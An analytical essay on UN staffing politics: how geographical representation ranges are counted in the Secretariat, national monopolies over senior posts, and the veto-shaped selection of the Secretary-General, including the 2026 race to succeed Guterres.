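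Some governments want the rules to cover more than the geographical posts. At a meeting of the Assembly's budget committee in February 2026, Angola, speaking for the African states, said that fair representation should apply regardless of the source of funding (UN Transcripts, *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting*, 2026). Russia complained that the Secretary-General's latest plan for staffing reform covered only "distribution", which refers to the geographical posts, and left out "representation" in the wider workforce.

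### The wider count of 2024

The Assembly had already widened the count once, in resolution 77/278, which added posts in special political missions and peacekeeping operations from 1 January 2024 if the regular budget paid for them. Language posts remained excluded. The Assembly also told the Secretary-General to recalculate the limits every year and review the whole system every five years. These changes appear in *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), a report by the UN's Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which examines the organization's spending for the Assembly.

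The number of geographical posts rose from 3,813 at the end of 2023 to 5,127 a year later. Over the same year, the number of unrepresented states fell from 21 to 17 and the number of underrepresented states from 39 to 31. Judging by the monthly figures, a successful recruitment drive does not appear to explain these changes.

| Date | Geographical posts | Staff who counted in them | Vacant posts |
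|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | 3,813 | 3,154 | 365 |
| 31 January 2024 | 5,102 | 3,901 | 862 |
| 31 December 2024 | 5,127 | 3,914 | 906 |

The number of staff who counted toward the target ranges rose by 747 in January and by only 13 in the other eleven months. Recruitment can't explain the January rise, because the UN hired just 104 people from outside into geographical posts all year. Nearly all of the 747 must already have been working for the UN in jobs that had not previously counted. Meanwhile, 215 officials with geographical status left.

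Five states stopped being unrepresented, each because of one person:

- Andorra had an official in a special political mission, and that job now counted.
- Angola and Belize each had a national whom the UN hired from outside. The Belizean came through the young professionals programme, a recruitment scheme for junior staff.
- Brunei and Guinea-Bissau each had an official who was already in the Secretariat and moved into a geographical post.

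Papua New Guinea became unrepresented when the only official counted toward its range left. Outside recruitment accounts for two of the five gains, and a single resignation or retirement could reverse any of them.

The new limits also helped underrepresented states. The minimum margin rose from 4.8 posts to about 8.6 when the UN recalculated it with the larger base, and the range for the smallest states changed from 3–14 to 2–19. A small state with two officials was now within range without gaining another, even though there were a third more posts to share out. Seventeen underrepresented states moved into range during 2024, and all of them had been only one or two officials short.

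The Secretariat had anticipated this effect in its 2018 assessment, which estimated that updating the limits would raise the number of states within range from 103 to 116 with no change in staff.

The widening had the opposite effect on larger states, because their lower limits rose with the base. Germany, Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand became underrepresented in 2024. The combined shortfall of all unrepresented and underrepresented states rose by more than 40 per cent, from 459 officials at the end of 2023 to 654 at the end of 2024, even though the number of such states fell by a fifth. The United States, China and Japan accounted for three-quarters of the 2024 shortfall.

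### Where the largest states stand

The latest full count is from the end of 2024. The table's figures for the United States, China and Japan are from two months earlier.

| State | Desirable range | Nationals who counted | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 543–734 | 435 | Underrepresented |
| China | 413–558 | 152 | Underrepresented |
| Japan | 204–276 | 84 | Underrepresented |
| France | 114–154 | 168 | Overrepresented |
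| United Kingdom | 115–156 | 141 | Within range |
| India | 73–98 | 84 | Within range |
| Russia | 57–78 | 68 | Within range |

Germany was seven officials below its range. By the end of December, the United States was 113 below its range, China 258 and Japan 122.

The label "underrepresented" can be misleading. The United States had far more nationals in geographical posts than any other country, and it was underrepresented only relative to a target that reflects its payments. Nationals of the five permanent members still made up about 24 per cent of the staff counted toward the targets, compared with 25 per cent in 2017.

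China's target has grown faster than its number of staff. In 2017 it had 87 officials who counted towards the target and was 82 short. By October 2024 it had 152 and was 261 short. Part of the increase came from a larger base of posts used to calculate targets, and most of the rest came from China's share of the regular budget, which had roughly doubled to about 15 per cent. A government can therefore argue that it is entitled to more Secretariat posts for its nationals as its payments rise, although the UN has been slow to appoint them.

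Among the overrepresented states, Kenya had 88 officials against an upper limit of 22, and Italy had 161 against 117. Kenya hosts a UN headquarters in Nairobi, which may have made it easier for Kenyans to be hired. The upper limits only weakly restrict hiring. Of the 104 people the UN hired from outside into geographical posts in 2024, 28 came from states that were already overrepresented.

### Recruitment and the budget cuts

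The UN tries to favour states below their range. According to the page on *geographical diversity* in a UN manual on staff selection, heads of departments pledge to fill at least half of their geographical vacancies with people from unrepresented or underrepresented states. In both 2023 and 2024, about a third of outside hires came from these states. The Assembly has asked how individual managers are doing against their targets, but the Advisory Committee complained that the Secretary-General's report left this out.

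Part of the problem is a lack of candidates. Between 2020 and 2024, each geographical vacancy attracted an average of 175 applications, only one of them from an unrepresented state, though some of these states are tiny. Applicants from underrepresented states did slightly better than everyone else. About 0.8 per cent of them got the job, compared with 0.6 per cent of applicants from overrepresented states. This is consistent with some preference for them, though they may also have been stronger candidates.

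The Assembly has encouraged the Secretary-General to bring every state into its range by 2030. In 2024 the UN hired 35 external candidates from states below their range. At that rate, and if no staff from those states left, filling the gap of 654 people would take almost 19 years.

Lack of money has since become the main obstacle. The UN was already short of cash in 2024 and restricted hiring for regular-budget jobs. The number of people recruited into geographical posts through the young professionals programme, one of the main routes for states below their range, fell from 35 to 16.

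Much deeper cuts followed. The 2026 budget largely reflects the Secretary-General's proposal to cut spending by 15 per cent and staffing by nearly 19 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*. The UN planned to abolish 2,900 positions on 1 January 2026, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). By mid-January it had approved 1,093 early departures. The workforce of the wider UN system, which includes the specialized agencies, shrank by about 12 per cent between 2024 and 2025, mostly because of budget cuts, according to the *HLCM 51st Session Final Report* (2026) from the CEB, the board of the system's chief executives.

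The effect on the geographical balance was still unclear in February 2026, when the Advisory Committee asked the Secretary-General to report on it. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, welcomed a fall in the number of unrepresented and underrepresented states between December 2020 and November 2025. But that number can fall for reasons unrelated to recruitment, as it did in 2024.

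The cuts could bring underrepresented countries closer to their ranges, because fewer posts mean lower targets. If the base fell by 19 per cent, from 5,100 to about 4,100, and the United States still paid 22 per cent of the budget, its lower limit would drop from 543 to about 436. The 435 Americans who counted towards the range in October 2024 would then be only one short of the limit, without the UN having hired anybody. This only illustrates the arithmetic, because some of those Americans will have left too and the 19 per cent includes posts outside the ranges.

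The United Nations staffing report forecasts that 512 officials with geographical status will reach the mandatory retirement age by the end of 2029. If the UN replaced none of them and the target ranges stayed the same, Britain would fall from 141 officials to 113, Russia from 68 to 56 and India from 84 to 66, leaving all three underrepresented. France would fall from 168 to 152, which would bring it within its range.

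The first five-yearly review of the system gives governments another chance to change the formula. The African states want options for adding posts and improving the method, and they expect worked-out scenarios at the Assembly session that begins in 2027.

### Does the nationality of ordinary staff change decisions?

The Secretariat is only one employer in the UN system. Parizek and Stephen's study of 35 UN bodies finds that their staff became more representative between 1997 and 2015. Because the study covers so many bodies, the wider recruitment it finds is less likely to be a product of one organization's counting rules, but the study does not measure changes in policy.

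A dozen people may work on a UN report before anyone outside sees it, so one official's influence is harder to identify than a judge's public vote. Researchers have therefore looked for jobs in which one official has wide discretion and leaves a record of the result.

Heinzel studied purchasing in aid projects. Contracts are a sensible place to look for divided loyalties, because an official can steer business to people at home. However, the loyalty in question is usually to the recipient country, which is seldom a dominant state.

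The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, is a closer comparison. Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2025), in *Biased Bureaucrats and the Policies of International Organizations*, argue that the biases of individual IMF officials affect its policies. If so, it matters whom the IMF hires, even below the top level. But officials' biases may come from their economics training or earlier careers as much as from their nationality, so replacing an American with a Brazilian who trained at the same American university might change very little.

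The desirable ranges also don't account for which jobs a country's nationals hold. A government that cares about sanctions on a neighbour would rather have one national drafting the reports on those sanctions than ten working on statistics.

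## Senior UN posts: the ban on national monopolies

The desirable ranges do not take rank into account, but the UN has a separate rule that no country should keep a senior post for its own nationals. The rule matters most for the two ranks directly below the Secretary-General (Under-Secretary-General and Assistant Secretary-General), whose holders run the departments and the larger field missions. The Secretariat has about 150 posts at these ranks.

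### What the resolutions require

Carver (2023) traces the rule through more than fifteen resolutions in *Ringfencing and the General Assembly*, a briefing for Blue Smoke, a group that monitors UN appointments. In resolution 35/210 (1980), the General Assembly declared that no post was "the exclusive preserve" of any state or group of states. In resolution 41/206 (1986), it asked the Secretary-General to try to replace each senior official with someone from another country unless he saw exceptional circumstances. Diplomats still cite the wording of resolution 46/232 (1992): "as a general rule", no national of a state should succeed a compatriot in a senior post, and no state or group of states should have a monopoly on senior posts.

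The phrase "as a general rule" has become the main loophole. According to Carver, permanent members with posts to protect tend to insist on it whenever the Assembly returns to the subject. Carver argues that a general rule allows only occasional exceptions, so a post that always passes from one national to a compatriot breaks even this weaker wording. That reading seems right, but no one is responsible for applying it.

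From 2003 to 2007 the Assembly also told the Secretary-General to report on compliance. Later resolutions were weaker. Those of 2017 and 2019 restated the ban on monopolies but left out the sentence on succession. Compliance with that sentence was easier to check, because it only required comparing the nationalities of an official and their successor. In 2021 the Assembly only welcomed the Secretary-General's "ongoing efforts".

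### Who holds the posts

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments* finds that at least 30 senior posts have had two or more holders from the same country since 2007. Twenty-three were in the Secretariat, where they made up about 15 per cent of the posts at the top two ranks. The other seven were in UN funds and programmes such as UNICEF. In the centre's table, which runs to 2024, the five permanent members of the Security Council account for 21 of the 30 posts: the United States for 12 (13 in the paper's text), Britain for five, Russia for two, and France and China for one each.

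The threshold for this count is low. Two Canadians headed the mission in Cyprus over six years, which could be a coincidence. Eight Ethiopians in a row led the force in Abyei, an area that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, but Ethiopia also supplied most of the troops.

Coincidence is a poor explanation for the posts at the top of the list. Twelve posts had each gone to a single country for 16 years or more. By 2024, only one of those runs had ended, Italy's 18 years at the head of the UN office in Vienna, while half of the 18 shorter runs had ended.

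Britain kept its hold on the humanitarian office in 2024 even though the UN had an obvious chance to end the practice. Martin Griffiths, the fifth Briton in a row to run the office, left in June for health reasons, and his Tanzanian deputy took over temporarily. In September, member states repeated the ban on monopolies in the Pact for the Future, a UN declaration. In October, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed former British ambassador Tom Fletcher despite open protest, as The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* describes.

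Britons received 5.3 per cent of all senior UN appointments between 1995 and 2022, according to NYU figures that Carver cites. If Britons had the same chance of filling each vacancy in the humanitarian office, the chance that five more would follow the first would be 0.053⁵, or about one in 2.4 million. Even if a quarter of the world's suitable candidates were British, the chance would be only about one in a thousand.

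Americans have led the Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA) since 2007. The third, Rosemary DiCarlo, was still briefing the Security Council on Sudan in October 2026 (DPPA, 2026). At least five Frenchmen have led peace operations since 1997, and four Chinese officials have led economic and social affairs since 2007.

Russia's case is less clear-cut. Russians ran the UN office in Geneva from 1993 to 2011, then the one in Vienna until 2019, and then Geneva again. In 2017 Guterres created the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and appointed a Russian, Vladimir Voronkov, to lead it. One appointment wouldn't show that the post is reserved for Russia, but the office's acting head in July 2026 was also Russian, Alexandre Zouev.

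Russians had also held the post of Assistant Secretary-General for the rule of law in peace operations since 2007. In October 2026 the United Nations chose Gleb Desyatnikov, Russia's ambassador to Jordan, as Assistant Secretary-General for Mine Action and Police in the same department, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *UN chief Guterres appoints Russian diplomat to top de-mining and peacekeeping role* (2026). The rule-of-law office used to include police and mine action, so this may be the same post with a new title.

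Americans have had the longest runs, as heads of UN funds and programmes. Every head of UNICEF since 1947 has been American. The current head succeeded another American, according to the United Nations' appointment notice, *Ms. Catherine M. Russell of the United States*. Americans have also led the World Food Programme (WFP), which delivers emergency food aid, since 1992.

| Country | Reserved post | Since | Latest known holder |
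|---|---|---|---|
| United States | UNICEF | 1947 | Catherine Russell, in office in May 2026 |
| United States | World Food Programme | 1992 | Luke Lindberg, appointed September 2026 |
| United States | Political affairs | 2007 | Rosemary DiCarlo, in office in October 2026 |
| France | Peace operations | 1997 | Jean-Pierre Lacroix, appointed 2017 |
| United Kingdom | Humanitarian affairs | 2007 | Tom Fletcher, appointed October 2024 |
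| China | Economic and social affairs | 2007 | Li Junhua, appointed 2022 |
| Russia | UN office in Geneva or Vienna | 1993 | Tatiana Valovaya, appointed to Geneva 2019 |
| Russia | Counter-terrorism (probably reserved) | 2017 | Alexandre Zouev, acting head in July 2026 |

### Why the ban fails

The Secretary-General makes the appointments to which the Assembly's rule against national monopolies applies, and in resolution 51/226 (1997) the Assembly let him fill the top two ranks outside the usual procedures. His lawyers later told the UN Appeals Tribunal, which hears staff disputes, that this discretion was "vast". Carver argues that the resolutions on monopolies count as staff regulations under Article 101 of the Charter and therefore bind the Secretary-General despite this discretion. Even if they do, an appointment that breaks them stands, and he has not had to explain it since the reporting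 requirement lapsed.

The Secretary-General faces consequences if he upsets a permanent member. Each of the five can veto his first term and his second, and Carver writes that they have used this power to extract promises of senior posts from candidates. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, Ban Ki-moon allocated the political, humanitarian, economic and rule-of-law posts to particular countries when he took office in 2007, and Guterres kept the arrangement. Both also needed the permanent members' money, and their votes for every peacekeeping mission.

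Other member states have only a weak reason to challenge a national monopoly on a senior post. If Britain lost the humanitarian post, each of the nearly two hundred others would gain only a small chance at one job, and many of them are lobbying for posts of their own. Britain would lose a near certainty, so it has a strong reason to press the Secretary-General.

Strictly enforcing the rule on succession might not achieve much either, because countries can move between posts. The Russian who took over in Vienna in 2010 succeeded an Italian, and when another Russian was appointed in Geneva in 2019, non-Russians had held that post for eight years. Neither appointment broke the rule, yet a Russian nearly always headed one of the two offices. Britain and France could similarly swap humanitarian affairs and peace operations every five years without anyone succeeding a compatriot. Only the ban on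 monopolies by a "group of States" would cover such a swap, and the resolutions don't define how many posts make a monopoly.

Carver wants the Secretary-General to explain every exception publicly and promptly, which would at least make each one embarrassing. Another proposal, limiting Secretaries-General to a single term, would end the bargaining over reappointment but not the bargaining before the first appointment, when Ban seems to have settled his list. Guterres's successor, due to take over in January 2027, will face the same pressure.

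### Where the American posts went

The posts that stay with one country don't fully show national representation, because a state can also lose posts in the rest of the Secretariat. The best long-run evidence comes from the *Yearbook of the United Nations*, which lists the holders of about 80 top Secretariat posts each year. Researchers identified each holder's nationality from 1947 to 2007 and compared each country's share of posts with its share of world population.

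By this standard, the most overrepresented countries were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Sweden had 0.1 per cent of the world's people and 4.3 per cent of the posts. China held an average of about 1 per cent of the posts over the whole period. Weighting the posts by importance, using ratings from two consultants with long UN experience, changes the results little.

Countries with more embassies abroad also held more senior posts. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts tended to rise by 0.6 to 0.7 points. This pattern held when each country was compared with itself over time, so it isn't just that rich countries have more of both. Embassies may still be a sign of a government's general interest in diplomacy, so opening more of them might not win any posts.

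Americans held over 30 per cent of senior posts in the UN's first years. Their share fell steadily until about 1980 and recovered slightly in the 1990s. The ban is unlikely to have caused the fall, which was over by the time the Assembly adopted resolution 35/210. More likely causes are the UN's growing membership and the return of West Germany and Japan, which had no senior posts for twenty years after the war.

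Most of the posts that Americans lost went to other rich democracies. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand held 41 per cent of senior posts in 1965 and 45 per cent in 2005, while their share of world population fell from 18 to 13 per cent. If those countries wanted much the same things as the United States, the change mostly redistributed posts within a like-minded group.

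To allow for this, the researchers built a second measure, which also gives a state credit for posts that its allies hold. They start with how two countries vote in the General Assembly:

similarity = 1 − 2 × (share of votes on which the two countries oppose each other)

Similarity runs from 1 for countries that never oppose each other to −1 for countries that always do. A state's influence score is the sum of every country's share of senior posts, each multiplied by that country's similarity to the state. The state's own posts count in full because its similarity to itself is 1.

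In an invented example, a dominant state has one ally and a group of rivals. The rivals oppose it on 70 per cent of votes, so their similarity to it is −0.4.

| Situation | Own posts | Ally's posts | Rivals' posts | Ally's similarity | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Half of its posts go to the ally | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| The ally then drifts away | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0.2 | −0.02 |

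A state can lose half of its posts to an ally and keep almost all of its influence, but it loses a great deal of influence if the ally's views change. Something similar happened to the United States. Between 1965 and 1980 its share of posts fell, but its influence score stayed level because allies were taking the posts. Around 1980 the score dropped below zero, and it stayed there until the data end in 2007.

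To find out why, the researchers recalculated the scores as if every pair of countries had kept voting as they did in 1950. The American decline almost disappeared. The posts had gone to countries that were American allies in 1950 but later disagreed more with the United States.

The earlier period therefore looks like redistribution. The later one may be dilution, but a composition rule did not cause it, and part of the change came from the United States' own votes. The Secretariat also did not become hostile by world standards, since senior posts allocated by population would have gone to officials from countries that opposed the United States even more often.

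All of this assumes that officials' views match their governments' votes, which is at best roughly true. The data probably also understate the American position, because they leave out the funds and programmes, where Americans held five of the seven posts on the NYU list.

Counting posts can also overlook the most important one. In the 1990s a Swede and then an Australian headed the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons, with an American as deputy. Press reports in 1999 alleged that the CIA had used the commission as cover to intercept Iraqi military communications. If the reports were right, having a non-American head did little to keep the commission independent of the United States.

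### Does a leader's country gain staff?

A senior official can also help compatriots get lower-level jobs. A study of 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022 tested this by checking whether a country's staff in an agency grew faster in years when one of its nationals was head or deputy head than in other years. It compared each country only with itself in the same agency, which removes permanent advantages such as having founded the agency.

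While a country had a leader in office, its professional staff grew about 4 percentage points faster per year, a large effect given average growth of about 2 per cent a year. A country with 100 professionals would have about four more the following year than otherwise, and about 20 more after five years.

There was no such effect on support staff, whom agencies mostly hire locally, which makes it less likely that the leader's country was simply becoming more involved with the agency in every way. Staff numbers also showed no unusual growth before the leader arrived. The study can't fully rule out that a government campaigned for the top job and for ordinary jobs at the same time.

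Voluntary funding seems to be one way an agency head's nationality affects staffing. Countries gave larger voluntary contributions to agencies headed by one of their nationals, and larger contributions were associated with more staff from the donor country. Donors can often supply people for the programmes they fund. The effect of the head's nationality on staffing also appeared larger in agencies that depended more on voluntary money, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

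The gain in staff from having a national as leader was clear for high-income countries up to 2010 and weaker afterwards, while for developing countries it became clear only after 2010. Staff numbers also rose for countries that voted like the leader's country in the General Assembly and for its partners in regional organizations such as the African Union. Some of the same countries could therefore keep benefiting when a leadership post passes from one ally to another.

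These estimates provide little direct evidence about reserved posts. UNICEF had an American head in every year of the study, so there are no years without one for comparison. The result must come from posts that passed from one nationality to another, and nobody knows whether the effect fades after the third or fourth compatriot in a row.

The same study looked at whether agencies perform worse when their staff are concentrated in a few nationalities. It measured concentration by squaring each nationality's share of an agency's staff and adding up the results. Ten nationalities with 10 per cent each give 0.10, while one with 50 per cent and five with 10 per cent each give 0.30. Among the 14 agencies with usable data, those with more concentrated staff tended to get lower performance scores. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small and the scores came largely from assessments by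 donor governments, which may judge an agency partly by how well it serves their own priorities.

### The case for reserved posts

Defenders of reserved posts can argue that senior jobs help keep major donors engaged with the UN. The Global Observatory's *UN80*, which criticizes the practice, describes this reasoning as a political calculation. Devex's *Longtime Biden aide appointed to lead UNICEF* reported that when President Biden's longtime aide Catherine Russell became head of UNICEF, an American supporter of the UN argued that the agency's largest donor should have someone there with "access to the top".

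The study of 25 agencies gives this argument some support, since countries with a national in charge contributed more. That is a reason to give donors a turn in the job, but it doesn't show that they need to keep it. If gaining a post makes a government more generous, rotating the post among several donors might raise more money than leaving it with one that already expects to keep it.

The United States cut its contributions under President Trump even though Americans led UNICEF, the WFP and the political affairs department. The Global Observatory argued in 2025 that rich countries' share of senior posts no longer matched their funding or political engagement, and that applying resolution 46/232 had therefore become much less risky.

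Guterres evidently disagreed. When the WFP job came open in 2026, 54 people applied and nine made the shortlist, according to Al-Monitor's *UN accepts Trump nominee to head World Food Programme* (2026). Guterres and the Chinese head of the Food and Agriculture Organization, who share the decision, chose Trump's nominee, Luke Lindberg. The United States kept the post despite the cuts, which suggests that its funding was not, strictly speaking, payment for the post.

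There is still a case for the choice. The United States remained the WFP's largest donor, and the cuts might have been deeper without an American in charge. ABC News' *UN appoints US agriculture official Luke Lindberg* (2026) reported that the agency was planning to help 110 million people out of as many as 266 million facing acute hunger, because it lacked money for the rest. Lindberg is the son-in-law of the Senate majority leader, and an agency short of money could reasonably want a head with access to Congress. American contributions over the next few years should give some idea of whether the choice worked.

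But this kind of access depends on a personal relationship and can end. Russell was valuable to UNICEF partly because she was close to Biden, who left office in January 2025. She was still on the UN list of senior officials in May 2026, more than a year into the term of a president with whom she had no such connection.

Money can't be the whole explanation, because Russia gives the UN little beyond its compulsory payments. Russia's posts make more sense as a way to keep a state with a veto cooperating. In July 2026 Zouev praised Russia's cooperation with the counter-terrorism office, although he is Russian and was speaking to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

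## Choosing the heads of the UN, the World Bank and the IMF

All five permanent members of the Security Council must consent to the choice of Secretary-General, so they can ask for senior posts in return. No national of those five countries has ever been Secretary-General. By contrast, the custom is for an American to run the World Bank, which lends to governments for development, and for a European to run the IMF.

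### From straw poll to appointment

Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the Security Council recommends a Secretary-General and the General Assembly appoints one. In practice the Council chooses. In 1946 the Assembly called it "desirable" for the Council to send a single name, and the Council has never sent more than one, according to *Power, Process and Participation* (2026) by the research group Security Council Report. The Assembly has never rejected a name. It last voted by secret ballot in 1966, when it reappointed U Thant by 120 votes to none, and it now usually approves by acclamation.

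A recommendation needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any permanent member can block it by voting against it. If all five permanent members support a candidate, only four of the ten elected members need to agree, so it would take seven elected members to block that candidate.

The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, puts a number on this difference. Imagine the fifteen members joining a candidate's supporters one by one in random order. The index is the share of orders in which a given member's arrival turns a losing group into a winning one. An elected member does this only by arriving ninth, after all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected members:

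C(9,3) × 8! × 6! ÷ 15! ≈ 0.19 per cent

The ten elected members together account for 1.9 per cent of orders, and each permanent member accounts for 19.6 per cent, about a hundred times an elected member's share. The index is only a rough guide because it treats an abstention as a refusal, while in practice a permanent member can let a candidate through by abstaining, as China eventually did for Kurt Waldheim in the 1970s.

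Straw polls began with a deadlock in 1981. Waldheim wanted a third term, and African states backed Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. China vetoed Waldheim, the United States blocked Salim, and sixteen formal ballots between 27 October and 17 November produced no winner. The Council's president, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, persuaded both men to step aside. He then gave the permanent members blue papers to mark which of nine new candidates they would "discourage", and gave all fifteen members white papers to mark those they would "encourage". Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru was acceptable to everyone.

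The Council has used some version of this system for every new Secretary-General since. Members mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In later rounds the permanent members use different-coloured ballots, which show whether a veto is likely but not whose.

### Whose turn is it?

The UN Charter does not mention regions in connection with the post of Secretary-General. The list of past holders takes its dates from the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) and its count of terms from Security Council Report.

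| Region | Secretaries-General | Terms | Years, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | Trygve Lie (Norway, 1946–52), Dag Hammarskjöld (Sweden, 1953–61), Kurt Waldheim (Austria, 1972–81), António Guterres (Portugal, since 2017) | 8 | 35 |
| Asia | U Thant (Burma, 1961–71), Ban Ki-moon (South Korea, 2007–16) | 4 | 20 |
| Africa | Boutros Boutros-Ghali (Egypt, 1992–96), Kofi Annan (Ghana, 1997–2006) | 3 | 15 |
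| Latin America | Javier Pérez de Cuéllar (Peru, 1982–91) | 2 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | None | 0 | 0 |

Western Europeans have held the post of Secretary-General for about 44 per cent of the UN's history, although the whole Western European and Others Group now makes up only 15 per cent of the members.

Nobody formally invoked regional rotation in the early selections of the UN Secretary-General. In 1981 the Organisation of African Unity declared that Africa's time had come. When Salim's candidacy failed, most of the new candidates came from Latin America, which thought it was next. African states claimed the post again in 1991 and got it with Boutros-Ghali. After the United States vetoed his second term in 1996, other regions held back so that another African could replace him. The following year the General Assembly formally asked that "due regard" continue to be given to regional rotation,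 using the Charter's phrase for geography in hiring staff.

The next turn seems to have resulted from a bargain. John Bolton, the American ambassador at the time, wrote that Asian states had backed Annan's second term in 2001 in exchange for African votes for an Asian candidate in 2006. All but one of the candidates that year were Asian, and Ban won.

From 1991 to 2006, the post went each time to the region that most states thought was due. But states had never agreed on an order, or on what happens to a region that misses its turn. According to Security Council Report, Council members have long held three views. Some think rotation is a principle to follow, some will vote for regional variety case by case, and others recognize no such principle.

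In 2016 it was generally agreed to be Eastern Europe's turn to supply the Secretary-General. Georgia had reminded every delegation two years earlier that the region had never done so, and many of the thirteen candidates came from there. Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, nevertheless led from the first straw poll. In the sixth, on 5 October, he received thirteen "encourage" votes, two "no opinion" and none against, and the Council recommended him the next day. Diplomats later told Security Council Report that they had put the candidates' qualities ahead of region. They had reason to say this whether or not it was true, but their account is believable because no member voted against Guterres in the last poll.

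The veto is also a particular obstacle for Eastern European candidates. Most of the region's governments were Soviet allies during the Cold War, and many later joined NATO, so at least one permanent member has nearly always had a reason to distrust a candidate from there. Eastern Europe seems to have lost its claim to the turn it missed, since none of the candidates in December 2026 is from the region and most states now regard Latin America and the Caribbean as next.

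### Why the permanent members can stay out

Any citizen of a UN member can be Secretary-General. Some observers think that nationals of the Security Council's five permanent members stay out to avoid an appearance of bias, according to the Congressional Research Service. A simpler explanation is that they would probably never win, because any permanent member can veto a candidate. An American, for example, would need Russian and Chinese consent.

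The veto also gives the permanent members most of what they could gain from having a compatriot in office. A permanent member that fears a hostile Secretary-General can vote against the candidate, and can do so again five years later, while a state without a veto has to find allies or win the post itself. Boutros-Ghali is the only Secretary-General to have sought a second term and been refused one, and a single state blocked him.

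A permanent member may also give its consent in exchange for a senior post. In December 1996 a permanent member, widely thought to be France, repeatedly marked "discourage" against Annan in the polls, until everyone supported him in the eighth. Security Council Report describes a general understanding that France gave way after being promised a senior UN post. A Frenchman took over UN peace operations the following year.

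Ban told the Council in December 2025 that the chance of a second term leaves Secretaries-General "overly dependent" on the permanent members. He recommended a single seven-year term. States had discussed changes to the term earlier that year while negotiating a resolution on the selection process, but the permanent members apparently accepted none of the proposals.

The custom still has some effect. Without it, a permanent member might offer its rivals enough to get a compatriot appointed, and that person would direct the whole Secretariat. Guterres has been able to criticize the permanent members in a way that an American or a Russian would find hard. On 5 December 2026 he said that Russia and the United States were involved in wars in which international law was being violated, and that this left the Council "paralysed", according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls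 UN chief election* (2026). But he was leaving office 26 days later, so neither country could punish him by denying him another term.

### The contest of 2026

Eight people were still competing to succeed Guterres on 5 December. Five come from Latin America and the Caribbean:

- Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body
- Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency
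- Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana's ambassador to the UN
- María Fernanda Espinosa, a former foreign minister of Ecuador
- Ivonne A-Baki, a former Ecuadorian ambassador

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* also listed two Africans in September: Macky Sall, a former president of Senegal, and Otunnu, who had broken the deadlock of 1981. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates entered the race later.

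A region's claim does not limit who can stand or who can nominate them. Tonga nominated A-Baki, and Antigua and Barbuda nominated Espinosa, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. When Burundi nominated Sall, Nigeria protested to the African Union that it was Latin America's turn, and that ignoring this would endanger Africa's interests "now and in the future". Nigeria's letter shows how rotation can work without enforcement, since states respect another region's turn to protect their own. The permanent members have much less need for this restraint because they have a veto regardless of whose turn it is.

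By mid-October, none of the seven candidates then in the race had the support of all five permanent members (ABC News, *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support*, 2026). The table shows the four leading candidates' results in the next two polls that counted the permanent members' votes separately. The November 20 figures come from Louis's *UNSC deadlocked over next secretary-general despite 40-day deadline* (2026), and the November 30 figures come from ABC News.

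| Candidate | "Encourage", 20 Nov | Permanent members against, 20 Nov | "Encourage", 30 Nov | Permanent members against, 30 Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grynspan | 10 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Nusseibeh | 7 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Rodrigues Birkett | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Grossi | 8 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Grynspan had enough votes in both polls and would have won without the veto. Nusseibeh was still one vote short on 30 November but had the fewest permanent members against her. If the remaining objector drops its opposition, the post could go to Asia for the third time rather than to Latin America.

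The Lowy Institute's *Asking “who will be the next UN Secretary-General” is the wrong question* says that a single "discourage" vote from a permanent member is enough in practice to block a candidate. As Annan's case shows, this holds only while the member maintains its objection. The article also names the United States and Russia as the likely objectors to Grynspan, though the ballots are secret.

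American officials have taken different positions on rotation. In November 2025 the United States called for a "purely merit-based" choice with candidates from every region. The special envoy Paolo Zampolli rejected rotation outright in October 2026, as Massoud reported. On 20 November the ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, said that the United States would "welcome and encourage and want" a Latin American, though it also wanted the best candidate, according to Al-Monitor's *US ‘would welcome’ UN leader from Latin America, says Waltz amid gridlock* (2026). If the Lowy Institute is right about Grynspan, the United States has endorsed the region while opposing its leading candidate. A state with a veto can accept rotation in principle because it can still block any individual candidate.

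An appeal to merit leaves the permanent members just as much freedom unless someone defines merit. During the 2025 negotiations, some of them argued that merit should come before everything else but resisted a more detailed description of the qualities the job requires. Other states complained to Security Council Report's researchers that, without one, "merit" mostly preserves the permanent members' discretion. The case for some flexibility is reasonable, since the UN may need a mediator at one time and a manager at another, but it would be stronger if the states making it were willing to explain their objections to particular candidates.

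The Charter doesn't provide for a missed deadline. Guterres has said that he won't stay on as a caretaker, according to Prokerala's *UN may need contingency plan*. There are two precedents from the Cold War:

- In 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed Lie's reappointment, and the Assembly extended his term by three years without a recommendation from the Council. The Soviet Union called this illegal.
- In 1961, after Hammarskjöld's death, the Council and the Assembly made Thant acting Secretary-General, and they gave him a full term a year later.

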